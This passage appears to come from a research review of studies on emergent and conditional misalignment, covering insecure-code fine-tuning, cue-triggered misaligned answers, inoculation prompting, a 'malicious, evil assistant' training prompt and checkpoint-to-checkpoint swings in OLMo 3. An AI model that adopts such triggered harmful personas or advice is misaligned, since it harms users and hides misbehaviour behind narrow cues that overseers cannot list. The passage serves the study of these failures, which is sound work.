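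Dubiński and colleagues found that common safety measures can do this by accident. They call the result conditional misalignment, because it appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training data. When they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversation, even 20% insecure code led to 22.3% of its answers being misaligned when it was told to format them as a Python string. The misaligned answers included the same harmful advice and extreme views as in the original experiment, so the behaviour extended well beyond code even though it depended on a narrow cue.

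Further training on good data worked better than dilution. After GPT-4o had learned from insecure code, the researchers trained it on 10,000 helpful conversations, which removed most of the misalignment. With the Python instruction, the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without the instruction.

After inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training data that accounts for the bad behaviour, the prompts that triggered the behaviour were less predictable. The team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. For the Hitler data, the training instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Some copies took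 on Hitler's identity again when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

The cues had less effect when the model was trained on answers it had written itself. GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers was misaligned 11.6% of the time under the exact training instruction, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the answers. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under similar or opposite instructions. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on the reasoning behind the answers also cut its misalignment rate, from 6.3% to 3.1%.

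Dubiński and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that these measures mostly undo the general change. So how informative a high narrowness score is depends on which prompts were tested. An average of 4.5% over the other prompts could come from a low rate under all of them or a high rate under one. Nobody can list every prompt that might resemble the training data.

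### The same fine-tuning at different checkpoints

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, kept the fine-tuning constant and changed the starting model. They fine-tuned successive pre-training checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with published intermediate versions, on each of three kinds of data: the outputs of an unnamed function, distances to an unnamed city, and insecure code. They tested whether the model could identify the function or city, and how much probability it assigned to misaligned answers to everyday questions.

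Some checkpoints generalised and others did not, and generalisation did not increase steadily with more pre-training. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, with the direction changing repeatedly from one checkpoint to the next.

They call this mode-hopping, and it was more pronounced in tests that used only prompts. In one test, each prompt contained sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the pattern. OLMo 3 32B got the final sum right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of pre-training, never after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% of the time after 2.21 trillion.

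Another test put about 90 facts from Hitler's biography in the prompt. From 2 trillion pre-training tokens onwards, the 32B model named him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as who his doctor was, varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. This complicates the existing-concept explanation, because the model reliably identified Hitler but only sometimes gave the facts associated with him.

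### Noise, optimisation or capacity

Wen and colleagues tested several less interesting explanations for the swings. General noise in evaluation is an unlikely cause, because performance on ten common datasets was stable over the same checkpoints. The swings also appeared when the researchers measured probabilities instead of counting right answers, so a sharp cut-off in the scoring did not create them.

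Ordinary optimisation could still make a model's weights move back and forth during training. Training a checkpoint for one more step on random pre-training data hardly changed its answers, even at a very high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints along an oscillating curve, which should cancel out back-and-forth movement, reduced the swings but did not remove them. These checks rule out a model that flips at every step, but the first would not detect a slower drift over many steps.

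The researchers ran all these checks on the prompting tests, so the fine-tuning results are more vulnerable to noise, even though they are averaged over four random seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein saw no consistent misalignment from insecure code in open models as small as OLMo, so the true effect may be close to zero. If it is, the measured effect could easily change sign by chance. The claim that insecure code makes some checkpoints safer needs to be tested again with more seeds.

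Wen and colleagues conjecture that the cause is limited capacity. On this account, general circuits compete with shallow ones that the model learned earlier, and the data in each stretch of pre-training determines which win. Consistent with this, the larger model generalised more often. The researchers also continued pre-training one checkpoint on data chosen to favour either the pattern or the arithmetic in the sums test, and its behaviour shifted steadily in the intended direction. This supports the claim about data, but a model could respond to its recent data without having limited capacity.

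A checkpoint also doesn't seem to have one overall mode. Across checkpoints, results on two film-review datasets had a correlation of only 0.43, and results on sentiment tasks were almost unrelated to results on topic tasks. Simplicity also poorly predicted which checkpoints would generalise. Seven measures based on activations or gradients had average correlations of 0.35 to 0.56 with generalisation, but the researchers had picked the best layer for each measure, and random numbers picked the same way reached 0.4.

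They also conjecture that the representations behind fine-tuning results may suddenly break and recover. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, give a reason to doubt that the representations disappear. They extracted directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy from 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, remained similar from one sampled checkpoint to the next, and still steered the finished assistant. The later checkpoints were far apart, so the study could have missed a brief break. But the directions may also have persisted throughout, while the model lost and regained the ability to access or use them.

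The choice of pre-training checkpoint can still affect a model's results after further training. Wen and colleagues compared a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens, which did well on their tests, with one at 4.9 trillion, which did badly. After the same training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of hard science questions and the later one 29.8%. After general assistant training, the earlier one scored 53% on resisting attacks that begin a harmful answer for the model to finish, and the later one scored 21%.

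### What one model cannot show

Comparing many models can show whether a relationship holds beyond the model where researchers first saw it. Predicting a model left out of the fit is a harder test. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted lines to four models and used them to predict the fifth. The lines explained a median of 94% of the variation in the fifth model for sycophancy, but only 67% for unsafe advice.

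The result can also depend on which models are in the sample. In Schreiber and Goldstein's data, the correlation between size and misalignment after training on insecure code came mainly from the few models above 200 billion parameters. They cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which larger models were, if anything, less misaligned. Most mechanism studies use models in that range.

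Models of different sizes also differ in their data and assistant training, so such correlations don't identify a cause. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* changed only the pre-training data, in small models trained from scratch on artificial tasks. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, one of which stood for misalignment. After pre-training, the models learned to prefer the other kind, and then learned the "misaligned" kind in one domain. When the share of "misaligned" answers in the pre-training data rose from 32.5% to 100%, their spread to other domains rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest. Pre-training data can therefore change how far the effects of the same fine-tuning spread, at least in a toy setting.

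In larger models, a model's state before harmful fine-tuning explains part of how it behaves afterwards. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compared the harmlessness scores of fine-tuned models and their pre-trained versions question by question, and found an average correlation of about 0.3. Activations before the harmful fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. The fine-tuning data must account for some of the rest, since different datasets made the same model misbehave on different questions.

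A study of one model can examine its mechanism in more detail, using patching and weight swaps to find what the model relies on. But it can't show whether a neighbouring checkpoint or another system prompt would have led to the same mechanism, or to any generalisation at all. For instance, the steering vector that represented Tokyo came from a single finished version of Gemma.

The two approaches would work well together. Researchers could take two neighbouring OLMo checkpoints, only one of which identifies the hidden city after fine-tuning, and train a steering vector at the city's codename in each. If the vector lets the failing checkpoint identify the city, the model already had a usable concept of the city and fine-tuning did not link the codename to it. If the vector fails too, the checkpoint may lack the connections needed to answer questions using that concept.
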